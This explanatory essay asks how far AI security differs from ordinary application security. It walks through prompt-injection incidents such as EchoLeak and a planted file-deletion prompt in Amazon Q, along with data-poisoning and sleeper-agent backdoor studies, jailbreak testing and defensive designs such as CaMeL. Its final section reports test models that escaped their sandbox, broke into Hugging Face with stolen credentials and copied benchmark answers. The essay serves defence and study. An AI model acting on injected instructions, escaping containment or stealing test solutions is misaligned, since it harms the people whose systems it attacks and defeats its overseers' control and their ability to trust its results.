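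The attempts were also weaker than a determined attacker's would be. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes the first 4,000 emails as mostly one-off tries. After about 500 emails, the assistant wrote in its memory file that the volume suggested a coordinated exercise, and it had begun skipping emails as probable attacks. Irarrázaval thought a patient attacker who exchanged twenty messages with the assistant would be more dangerous.

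A perfect score also covers only the attacks that the testers tried. In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a test it had commissioned, in which none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against its coding assistant. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on the same assistant that worked about 80% of the time. Strictly speaking it was not prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions planted by the attacker, but that distinction would matter little to the assistant's users.

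An engineer can learn the arithmetic of failure rates in an hour. It takes longer to get used to asking how often a defence fails and how much harm each failure would do, instead of treating a flaw as either open or fixed. People who run spam filters or fraud checks already work this way. The need to think statistically about failure is therefore another reason to retrain existing staff, though this may not apply to measuring the failure rate, which is harder.

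### Flaws with no line of code to patch

A developer can fix an SQL injection flaw by rewriting the faulty line. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of weights that training adjusts all together, so nobody can point to the one that makes the model misbehave. The developer can train the model further, filter its inputs and outputs, or retrain it from scratch on different data. Further training may reduce the bad behaviour without removing its cause, and may also break something that worked before.

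Data poisoning makes this problem harder because the attacker plants the flaw and then hides it. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker would have to poison more of it, which made the attack look less practical as models grew.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the percentage of training documents that are poisoned hardly matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned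 documents through the training text and ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

Souly and colleagues wanted a backdoor that was harmless and easy to measure, so they chose a trigger phrase that would make the model produce gibberish. They measured the change in perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and took an increase of more than 50 as a sign that the backdoor worked.

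The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but it did not work with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 documents were still enough. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same average length. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the amount of clean data grew a hundredfold.

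The study does not show that 250 web pages could corrupt a commercial chatbot. Gibberish is simple to teach, and a backdoor that made an assistant leak files in particular circumstances might take more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a well-behaved assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the training data, for reasons they could not determine.

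Even so, the study shows why a developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger cannot confirm that further training has removed the backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally in ordinary tests because they do not contain the trigger, and the developer cannot write a test that does.

Application security has dealt with hidden flaws before. In 1984 Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that inserts a backdoor into the programs it builds and leaves no trace of it in their source code. Security teams also routinely check where third-party components come from. Most companies never train a language model, so for them a poisoned model is a defective component from a supplier, and they can replace it as they would a bad software library.

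This answer works up to a point for those companies, which can list the models they use, verify that each file came from its supplier and switch when the supplier issues a better one. However, a digital signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since the supplier signed it, not what was in the training data. A programmer can remove Thompson's backdoor by rebuilding the software with a compiler known to be clean, but rebuilding a large model costs far more, and the supplier would first have to find 250 bad documents among hundreds of millions. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own mail archive, like the maker of the email assistant, takes on a smaller version of the same task.

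The supplier therefore needs people who understand how training data shapes a model, what further training can and cannot remove, and how to search for a behaviour without knowing what triggers it. A competent application security engineer would not have learned any of this on the job. Of the four premises, this one best supports a separate body of knowledge, although few organisations need to employ people who have it.

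### Testing a system whose answers vary

A tester who finds an SQL injection flaw can usually reproduce it by sending the same input. A language model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth, because its software normally picks each token partly at random. In their paper on AVISE, a framework for automating security tests of AI systems, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) therefore argue that testers need to combine the results of many runs under the same conditions.

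Someone then has to decide which answers count as failures. A database that returns other customers' records has failed, but a model's answer may be harmful only in part, or wrong in a way that makes it useless to an attacker. Thousands of answers are too many to read, so testers often use another model as a grader. The grader that Lempinen and colleagues built gave the correct verdict 92% of the time. When few attacks succeed, a grader with that accuracy can still be wrong about most of the attacks it flags as successful. If 10 attacks in 1,000 succeed and the grader is wrong 8% of the time in both directions, it will flag about nine of the real successes and about 79 of the failed attacks, so roughly nine in ten of its flags will be false.

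Researchers guard against this in several ways. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes manual checks of every successful attack to make sure that none had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of three Anthropic models by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, involved far too many attempts to check by hand. Instead, a panel of five models judged every apparent success, and the institute counted it only if at least four agreed. A panel reduces random errors, but it can still be wrong if all five models share a blind spot.

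Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an example of the routine work. To test its coding assistant, the company wrote 61 malicious requests and 61 that were legitimate or at least permitted, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities, and ran each one ten times. Without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the others. The second figure matters because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first. Repeating the requests shows how much the model's answers vary, but not whether the 61 malicious requests are a fair sample of what attackers will ask for.

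Testers need to know about training to interpret a model's scores. Gray Swan's benchmark uses attacks that people submitted in public competitions against particular models. Contestants often tailored their attacks to those models, so those models do worse on the benchmark than models that were not in the competition. Anthropic stopped reporting scores for the targeted models because the comparison would have been unfair to them. A tester who did not know this might conclude that the newer models were more secure than they were. A model can also appear more secure than it is if its developer trained it on the attacks that a tester later uses. Anthropic also keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have had less training to refuse requests, so that it can measure the models' capabilities separately from their tendency to refuse.

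Security testers may recognise more of this than AI specialists expect. They have used fuzzing since 1990, feeding a program large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Free tools such as garak and PyRIT now automate much of the work of attacking language models, and a penetration tester can learn to run them. Testers' ingenuity is useful too, because, according to Nasr and colleagues, human ingenuity finds most new attacks in conventional security and still routinely beats automated methods against language models. They complain that too many AI researchers evaluate defences against fixed lists of old attacks, whereas security engineers have long assumed that the attacker knows how the defence works and will adapt to it.

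The tools still require judgement. A crash during fuzzing is easy to recognise, but identifying a harmful answer requires a grader, and someone has to check the grader. Lempinen and colleagues, who are promoting their own framework, say that Garak relies heavily on fixed sets of attacks and has a high margin of error. They also say that the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox covers many kinds of model but takes specialist knowledge to set up.

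How much a tester needs to know about running experiments depends on the job. A company that wants to know whether a stranger's email can make its assistant forward confidential mail can train a penetration tester to check, since the tester only has to see whether the mail was sent. A model developer may need to know whether a new model resists attack better than the last one, or whether a defence will hold against people who have studied it. This work is closer to running an experiment, and the tester must be able to choose a fair sample, estimate the grader's errors and tell whether the model was trained on the test.

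## How much of AI security is ordinary application security?

A company that builds on someone else's model still has to secure everything around the model, and most of that is ordinary software. Opponents of a separate discipline conclude that existing security teams should take on AI and learn what is new as they go. Their case depends on how much of the work is familiar and whether existing methods can handle the rest.

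### The argument from practice

Viswanath Chirravuri, who is responsible for AI security governance at Thales's cybersecurity business, argues in *Why AI Security Is Just Application Security* (2026) that companies should stop treating AI security as a separate field: "It is application security." Engineers still ask whether they can trust the input, whether a program has only the access it needs, and where its parts came from. Chirravuri sees only one new thing, which is that the system no longer behaves the same way every time, but also concedes that the real weaknesses of AI systems are in places security scanners were never built to examine.

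EXIN, a body that certifies IT professionals, makes the same case attack by attack. It treats prompt injection as a problem of input validation, the checks any program should run on what it receives. It treats data poisoning as a supply-chain problem, like a compromised open-source library, and compares model theft to the theft of source code. EXIN accepts that natural-language prompts give attackers a new way in, and that companies must vet new suppliers of models and data and add weights and training data to their lists of valuable assets. But it thinks existing security programmes can handle all of this.

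EXIN also argues that a company that makes AI security a separate function will pay for parallel teams, tools and governance, and will miss problems where the two programmes meet. The email assistant shows how a problem could be missed. An AI team might test how often the model obeys instructions hidden in an email, while an application security team tests whether the mail tool checks who has logged in. Neither would necessarily ask whether the mail tool should accept a recipient's address taken from a stranger's email.

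The forecast is plausible, but EXIN gives no figures for what separate teams cost or how often such gaps occur. Merging the teams also has risks. Most of the businesses in Microsoft's 2020 survey lacked suitable tools for protecting machine learning, so an existing team that is assigned the work may not do it.

EXIN's comparisons are more useful for deciding who should own a problem than for solving it. Input validation works well when a programmer can describe legitimate input, such as a date or a postcode. An assistant that reads mail has to accept almost any text, and no filter reliably separates an attacker's instructions from the rest. A team that handles input validation could reasonably take responsibility for prompt injection, but validation would not be enough to prevent it.

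NHI Mgmt Group, which specialises in securing the accounts and credentials that software uses, disagrees with Chirravuri. It describes AI security as "AppSec plus model and data governance, not AppSec renamed". It wants companies to keep an inventory of their models, record where training data came from, and monitor the output of models in use. EXIN also wants inventories, vetting and new monitoring, so the two agree on much of the work. But NHI Mgmt Group would write separate requirements for AI because it fears that general application security standards would dilute them.

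All of these views suit someone's business. EXIN warns against separate certifications for AI security but is developing an AI security certificate, which it says will teach the subject as an extension of existing work. Thales sells security products. NHI Mgmt Group sells a course and based its analysis on a blog post by Protect AI, which sells security tools made for AI. None of them offers measurements, so test results deserve more weight.

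### Microsoft's tests of 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 to attack the company's AI products before outsiders could. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 24% of the products were models on their own. The other 76% were apps and features, plug-ins, and copilots (assistants built into other software), so the team was mostly testing systems in which the model was one component.

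One of these systems processed video and used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free video library. The testers found that an attacker could upload a malicious video file and make the server send requests to addresses inside the company's network. This flaw, called server-side request forgery, has its own entry in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access, which didn't require changing the model or knowing how it worked.

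Researchers found a flaw in how GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot sent their answers. The answers were encrypted, but an eavesdropper could work out the length of each token and use the lengths to reconstruct the text. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the attack exploited no weakness in the model and that only a more secure way of sending the data could stop it.

The team also found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Much academic research uses gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter a model's output. Computing them takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial products do not allow. Real attackers seem not to need them. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages that had evaded a machine-learning phishing detector, apparently by design,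 with tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo. A tester who can write a persuasive prompt and understands the surrounding software can do a lot of damage without using gradients.

In one operation, the testers used both kinds of skill. They wrote prompt injections in languages for which the model had little training data, and used them to find the names of the application's internal functions. A second injection, hidden in content for the model to process, made it write a script that called those functions. The testers then ran the script and extracted private user data. Someone who tested only the model might have recorded odd answers but missed the data theft, and a conventional tester might never have found the functions.

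These findings suggest that a large part of AI security is ordinary application security, but they do not show how large. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not break down their findings into ordinary and AI-specific flaws, and their seventh lesson is that language models "amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones". Only one of their five case studies, on FFmpeg, involves an ordinary software flaw. In two others, the testers used a jailbreak to get illegal content or to automate a scam. The remaining two, on how a chatbot treats users in distress and on gender bias in generated images, involve no attacker and are safety problems in the narrower sense. An application security engineer would probably not have looked for any of these four problems. But the team chose the cases to illustrate its lessons, so they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of problem is.

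Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to become like the buffer overflow, which still occurs but which layered defences and better design have largely brought under control. Eleven months later, David C of the NCSC classed buffer overflows among the flaws that have a kind of fix prompt injection lacks. The two views are compatible if the improvement comes from limiting the damage prompt injection can do. Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft seems to have had this in mind, since it advises developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output.

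### One red team or two

If the best attacks cross the boundary between model and software, one team should arguably test both. Sinha and colleagues, who found almost no overlap between the published work of AI red teams and conventional ones, call AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of the older practice. They reason that a red team exists to imitate real attackers, who take the easiest way into a system whether or not it runs through the model. A team that tests only the model, or only the software, therefore does not imitate a real attacker.

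Some critics think AI red teams lack much of the discipline that conventional security red teams have developed over decades. A conventional team agrees on rules of engagement with its client before it starts, covering what it may attack, which methods it may use and how it will report the results. It also bases its tests on the known habits of particular attackers. AI teams often leave both the rules and the attackers vague, and may work hard to make a model produce text that anyone could find with a web search. Most of their tools are research code that nobody maintains regularly.

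AI teams also have weaker habits of disclosure, the practice of privately warning everyone affected by a flaw so they can fix it. In one case, researchers found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models and reported it to the company, which patched the flaw. Google later released models with the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

Conventional security teams also need to learn attacks such as data poisoning and model extraction, and to design tests for behaviour that appears only sometimes or in rare situations. Their reports have to change too, because some flaws have no patch to recommend. Sinha and colleagues note that security teams have faced such flaws before. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, and neither does the insecure system that directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet.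 Defenders block known attacks, make new ones harder to carry out, and add other layers of protection.

Some researchers want to keep the two practices apart, with separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate rewards for finding them. They worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues answer that even if AI and software differ in kind, attackers will use both. That is a good reason to test a finished product with a combined team, but a weaker one for merging the research, since someone looking for a backdoor in a model's training data has little need for rules of engagement.

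The merger they propose would also keep specialists. They recommend conventional teams "augmented with additional AI expertise", or AI teams with more cybersecurity expertise. In Abbott's terms, the first arrangement would leave the established profession in control, with AI specialists working under it.

### Five incidents

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz examined DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer whose R1 model had just made it famous. They listed about 30 of its public web addresses, checked them for unusual open connections, and within minutes found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained over a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek promptly closed the database when Wiz reported it. Wiz concluded that the immediate risks to AI applications come from the infrastructure around them.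 Wiz has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it fits this case.

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, worded as if for a human reader so that Microsoft's injection filter would miss them. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential files. The instructions would lead Copilot to put confidential data into an image's web address, and the employee's browser would send the data out when it tried to load the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

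Two more cases followed in July 2025. The security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire, a recruitment chatbot that Paradox.ai ran for McDonald's. They logged in to an old test account with the password "123456", then found they could read other applicants' records by changing a number in a request. The system held tens of millions of records. In the other case, an intruder exploited an access token with excessive permissions to add a prompt to Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, instructing it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the altered version but said an error in the added code had kept it from running.

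The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 was far more costly. As Constantin (2026) recounts in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, it began in June when an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already identified the engineer's colleagues. In September they posed as an employer and gave another engineer a coding test containing malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer, "together with an internal AI tool", to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script and emptied the wallets.

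Ori Segal heads Cybore, a security company that sells software for detecting suspicious activity in video calls. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he told The Jerusalem Post that the internal AI tool was the only new element of the attack. He said the rest was conventional, including a deployment permission that was too broad. Neither account explains how the attackers used the tool. They may have manipulated a model, or they may have just used the access the tool already gave an employee, which would be a familiar failure of access control.

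| Incident | Way in | The model's part | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Database with no password | None | Ordinary |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Instructions hidden in an email | Put confidential data into an image's web address | Acts through the model |
| McHire, July 2025 | Guessable password and a missing permission check | None | Ordinary |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Access token with excessive permissions | Would have carried out the planted instructions | Ordinary way in, with an attack aimed at the model |
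| Binance, October 2026 | Malware and stolen credentials | Unclear | Mostly ordinary |

These five cases were hand-picked, so they cannot show what share of AI security incidents come from ordinary flaws. They are well known and have a reasonably clear public record, and a different five could easily reverse the balance. Researchers found the flaw in three of them, so the table also mixes weaknesses with actual attacks. The public record is probably skewed towards ordinary flaws, because an open database is easy to recognise, whereas an assistant that has followed a hidden instruction may leave logs that look like normal work. The table does show that a company with excellent specialists in model behaviour can still lose its users' data because of a missing password.

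### Designs that limit a manipulated model

Cases like EchoLeak are the hardest to classify as ordinary application security, because the attack went through the model. But a secure system can contain insecure components if the controls around them are good enough. Several researchers have used this old engineering principle to design AI systems that should stay secure even when an attacker fools the model.

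*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that once a model has taken in untrusted text, the system around it must make it impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper describes six ways to build a system that follows this rule to some degree.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
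|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of commands and never sees the results | Very little through outside text, because none reaches the model |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
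| Dual model | One model uses tools but never reads outside text, and another reads it but has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model produces |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside text | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps that come before the deletion |

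Application security engineers would recognise most of these defences. Denying tools to the model that reads untrusted text applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege. Fixing the plan in advance resembles control-flow integrity, which stops an attacker from changing the order in which a program's steps run. In the dual-model pattern, the first model can write "send this to the address in $VAR$" without seeing the address, and ordinary software fills it in later. The placeholder works rather like a parameter in a parameterised query.

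Suppose an employee tells the email assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. With a fixed plan, the assistant reads the calendar and then sends one email to one address. An attacker who puts instructions in a calendar invitation cannot add a recipient or make the assistant delete anything, but could change the contents of the email.

The plan gives less protection when the employee is replying to the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that hidden text in the attacker's email could make the assistant find sensitive information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters, so even a careful employee could approve the message. To stop this, the system has to track where information came from and where it may go.

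### CaMeL and the email assistant

CaMeL is a system that does this kind of tracking. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, mostly at Google and ETH Zurich, described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It combines the code-then-execute pattern with access rules for data. Suppose the employee asks the email assistant to answer a supplier's latest message with the delivery date from the company's project notes. A version of the assistant built on CaMeL would work as follows:

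1. A planning model receives the employee's request, but not the supplier's email or the notes. It writes a short program that fetches both, extracts the delivery date and sends it to the supplier.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs to extract something from text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model that has no tools. This model has to answer in the form that the program specifies, in this case a date.
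4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from that data inherits the labels.
5. Before a tool does anything with consequences, the interpreter compares the labels with the company's rules. If the rules don't allow the action, it stops or asks the employee.

An attacker who has taken over the supplier's mailbox might hide in the email an instruction to find and forward salary files. The program has no step that searches for salary files, and the model that reads the text can't search for them either. Even if the attacker rewords the instruction 500 times, the most the model can do is return the wrong date.

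The rules also catch some legitimate messages. If the project notes are for employees only, the interpreter will ask the employee for approval before sending the supplier even a correct date. The employee can easily check a single date and address, but someone who has to approve fifty messages a day may stop reading them. The company therefore needs ordinary access control rules that are strict about salary files and relaxed about delivery dates.

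Debenedetti and colleagues measured how much CaMeL reduces usefulness on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. Some requests don't suit any design of this kind. If the employee says "do whatever Maria asks in her email", the planning model cannot write the program without reading Maria's email, which the design forbids.

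Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe case by case how much usefulness an assistant loses under their patterns, though they do not measure it. They expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little, because the steps it takes should rarely depend on what a stranger has written. A coding assistant would lose more. In the safest version they consider, it never sees other people's code or examples, only strictly formatted descriptions of what the code does, with function names limited to perhaps 30 characters. They doubt that anyone can give reliable safety guarantees for general-purpose assistants built on current language models, and advise developers to build assistants for specific jobs.

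This is good evidence for the application security side. The most dependable protection against the best-known AI attack comes from isolation, restricted permissions and control over where data goes. A competent engineer could learn to apply these designs without knowing how to train a model. But machine-learning security researchers also helped develop them. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who are known for attacking machine-learning systems, worked on CaMeL alongside Christoph Kern, a Google engineer who has long worked on eliminating injection flaws from web software.

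Supporters of a separate discipline can reply that these designs limit the damage a manipulated model can do but don't make its output reliable. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, a malicious email can still make the summary leave out a warning from the bank or give the wrong account number for a supplier. CaMeL's rules would not block the summary, because it goes only to the employee, who is entitled to read it. The employee may then pay the wrong account. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in recruitment, where a CV can make the model that reads it report extra years of experience. Restricting tools also doesn't prevent jailbreaks, in which the harm is the text itself. A spam filter or fraud detector may have no tools to restrict, so its owner needs a model that is harder to fool.

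## Where does AI security end and machine-learning research or AI safety begin?

Academics in adversarial machine learning have done most of the work on making models harder to fool. Security practitioners have complained for years that academic papers study attackers who have unrealistic capabilities or who use difficult methods when easier ones would work. The boundary between AI security and AI safety is harder to draw, because an AI system can now break into a computer without anyone choosing the target.

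### Small changes to random images

Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, put the field's output at more than 2,300 papers in six years. Many of those that proposed defences tested them in the same way. The researchers took an image and looked for the small change that would do the most damage:

maximise L(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ < ε

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, and δ is the change to the pixels. L measures how wrong the model's answer is, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. Researchers usually used the model's gradients to search for δ, then reported how often the model still answered correctly after the worst change they could find.

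In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found well over fifty papers in which the attacker has to start from a randomly drawn image and may alter it only slightly, supposedly so that nobody will notice. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to obey such a rule and could not find a convincing one.

The usual example was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Someone who wants cars to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. The car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, since the wind also blows them over. A person who illegally streams a boxing match does need to get past a copyright detector, but the changes can be obvious, because viewers will watch a cropped picture. Malware authors can rewrite as much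 of a program as they like, provided it still does its damage.

The measure of a change's size was also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change.

Four of these five critics worked at Google Brain, and one of them, Ian Goodfellow, had co-written the 2013 paper on adversarial examples. They exempted earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism because the attackers there were real, and they accepted that small changes to inputs were worth studying for reasons other than security.

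### What attackers were doing instead

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do. Four of its six authors worked in industry. A security company gave them access to a commercial detector that compares screenshots of web pages with sites that phishers often imitate. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might have been adversarial examples, the same 100 that Microsoft's red team cited.

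Besides cropping or stretching logos, the phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages and blurred its logo on 23. Some pages left out the name or the logo, and one misspelled "password" as "Passwrd". Apruzzese and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone had computed gradients to make these pages, but conceded that only the attackers could know for certain. The sample is also limited to pages on which the detector was uncertain, so an attack that made it confident in a wrong answer would never have reached the analysts.

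An attacker also usually faces more than a model. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers, which look in turn for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour and forbidden content. The deep-learning models that academics often attack are mostly in the last layer. A spammer whose post disappears can't tell which layer caught it, and sending thousands of test posts to find out would trigger the first layer.

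Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that the four leading academic security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of the 88, 89% covered only deep learning and 63% used images, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only a fifth included experiments on real systems, and 27% never mentioned cost. Because these were security conferences, the complaint applies to security researchers as well as to machine-learning researchers who moved into security.

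### The case for assuming the worst

Researchers reply that a defender cannot know who will attack next year or with what tools. A defence that works only against ignorant or lazy attackers may fail as soon as a more capable one takes an interest. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke seven of nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The seven had seemed strong because they made the gradients useless to standard attacks, but the harmful changes still existed, and better attacks found them. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had overturned in three papers, and took this as a sign that the score researchers favoured was unreliable. The count also supports testing defences with worst-case attacks, because those attacks exposed the bad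 scores.

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that research may assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, but they object to companies spending money on defending against that attacker first when simpler ones already get in. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) came to a similar view in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, after surveying 271 practitioners. They found that the six attacks researchers study most could all apply to systems in use, but that research often assumed attackers had information they would seldom have.

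Work since 2025 suggests that the boundary depends on whether the attacker can obtain the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack on Magika, a model that Gmail uses to identify a file's type and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika, so anyone could compute its gradients. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file made Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases, and Google then deployed a hardened version in Gmail. The paper acknowledges that real attackers might not use gradients. It assumes they would run a similar search with random changes, in which case using gradients would save effort.

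Network intrusion detectors are at the other extreme. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot see such a model's gradients or query it. The measurements the model uses also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change one freely. The paper repeats the finding that nobody has shown a real attacker using gradients to evade one of these detectors, and argues that most defences against such attacks require too many resources for what they achieve.

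The complaint is much weaker for language models, because attacking them requires so little. Anyone who can send an email can attempt an indirect prompt injection. Academics described that attack, with a realistic threat model, at the AISec workshop in 2023. That was two years before the disclosure of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that could be exploited the same way.

### Papers and vulnerability reports

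The two groups also differ in what they do with a new attack. An academic writes a paper, which has to contain something new and usually compares the attack with earlier ones on a shared benchmark. If the researchers built the target themselves, they have no supplier to warn and no users at risk. Other researchers try to reproduce or beat the result, which is easier if they have the code. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only 51% of the papers they reviewed came with code. They suspect that some researchers withhold it because they fear criticism, and they want the field to treat mistakes as something to learn from.

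Someone who finds a flaw in a commercial product reports it privately to the supplier, naming the affected version, giving the steps to reproduce the flaw and setting a deadline for publication. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes after 45 days and Google's Project Zero after 90, whether or not a patch is ready. The deadline gives the supplier time to protect users and a reason not to delay. A report succeeds if it leads to a fix, even if the method is decades old.

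Some academics have adopted this practice, including those who extracted training data from ChatGPT in 2023 and gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing. But it doesn't fit model flaws very well. A technique that works on one developer's model may work on several others, so it isn't obvious whom to tell. If further training reduces an attack's success rate from 60% to 5%, the supplier and the researcher can reasonably disagree about whether the flaw is fixed. If no complete fix exists, publishing the full method may help attackers for years. The habits of vulnerability researchers are still a good start for academics who study systems in use, but they don't settle what counts as a fix.

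### Sorting harm by intent

Lin and colleagues separate AI safety from AI security by whether someone intends the harm. They class misaligned goals, which differ from what the developer intended, as a safety problem, and data poisoning and jailbreaks as security problems. Some researchers, however, treat resistance to attack as part of safety. Three cases show where the rule works and where it is difficult to apply.

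A student who has read about jailbreaks might, out of curiosity, ask a chatbot to play a chemist in a film and get it to explain how to make a dangerous drug. Lin and colleagues count anyone who seeks an unauthorised objective as an adversary, so this is a security matter even though the student means no harm. If a screenwriter types the same words with no intention of getting round a rule and receives the same recipe, the difference in intent makes it a safety failure. The developer sees identical text in both cases and has to change the same model, probably by training it to refuse such requests, which Lin and colleagues list among the tools of safety. Classifying the two cases by intent therefore doesn't settle which team should do the work.

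The rule is more useful for a poisoned model. Suppose a company finds that its assistant recommends one supplier whenever an email mentions a particular trade fair. Someone may have planted messages in the training data, or the data may happen to include a lot of enthusiastic mail from that fair. Either way, the company first has to find those messages and retrain the model without them. The next step depends on the cause. If an attacker planted the messages, they may try again with different wording, so the company should also examine everything else from the same source and keep quiet about how it found the messages.

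Safety researchers have also borrowed the idea of a backdoor. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The team then applied ordinary safety training, which mostly failed to remove the behaviour in the largest models. The experiment is relevant both to models that an attacker has poisoned and to models that have learned to behave deceptively on their own. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has much the same problem in both cases.

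### Break-ins without an attacker

The third case was hypothetical until July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two faults in the company's software. The agent then gained higher privileges and moved through the internal network, carrying out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know whose model it was.

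OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had been testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work and switched off the filters it uses in its products. The test environment had no direct access to the internet, only to a server that supplied software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and worked their way to a machine with internet access. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, but they inferred that it might hold the benchmark's solutions, broke in using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and copied the solutions from its database.

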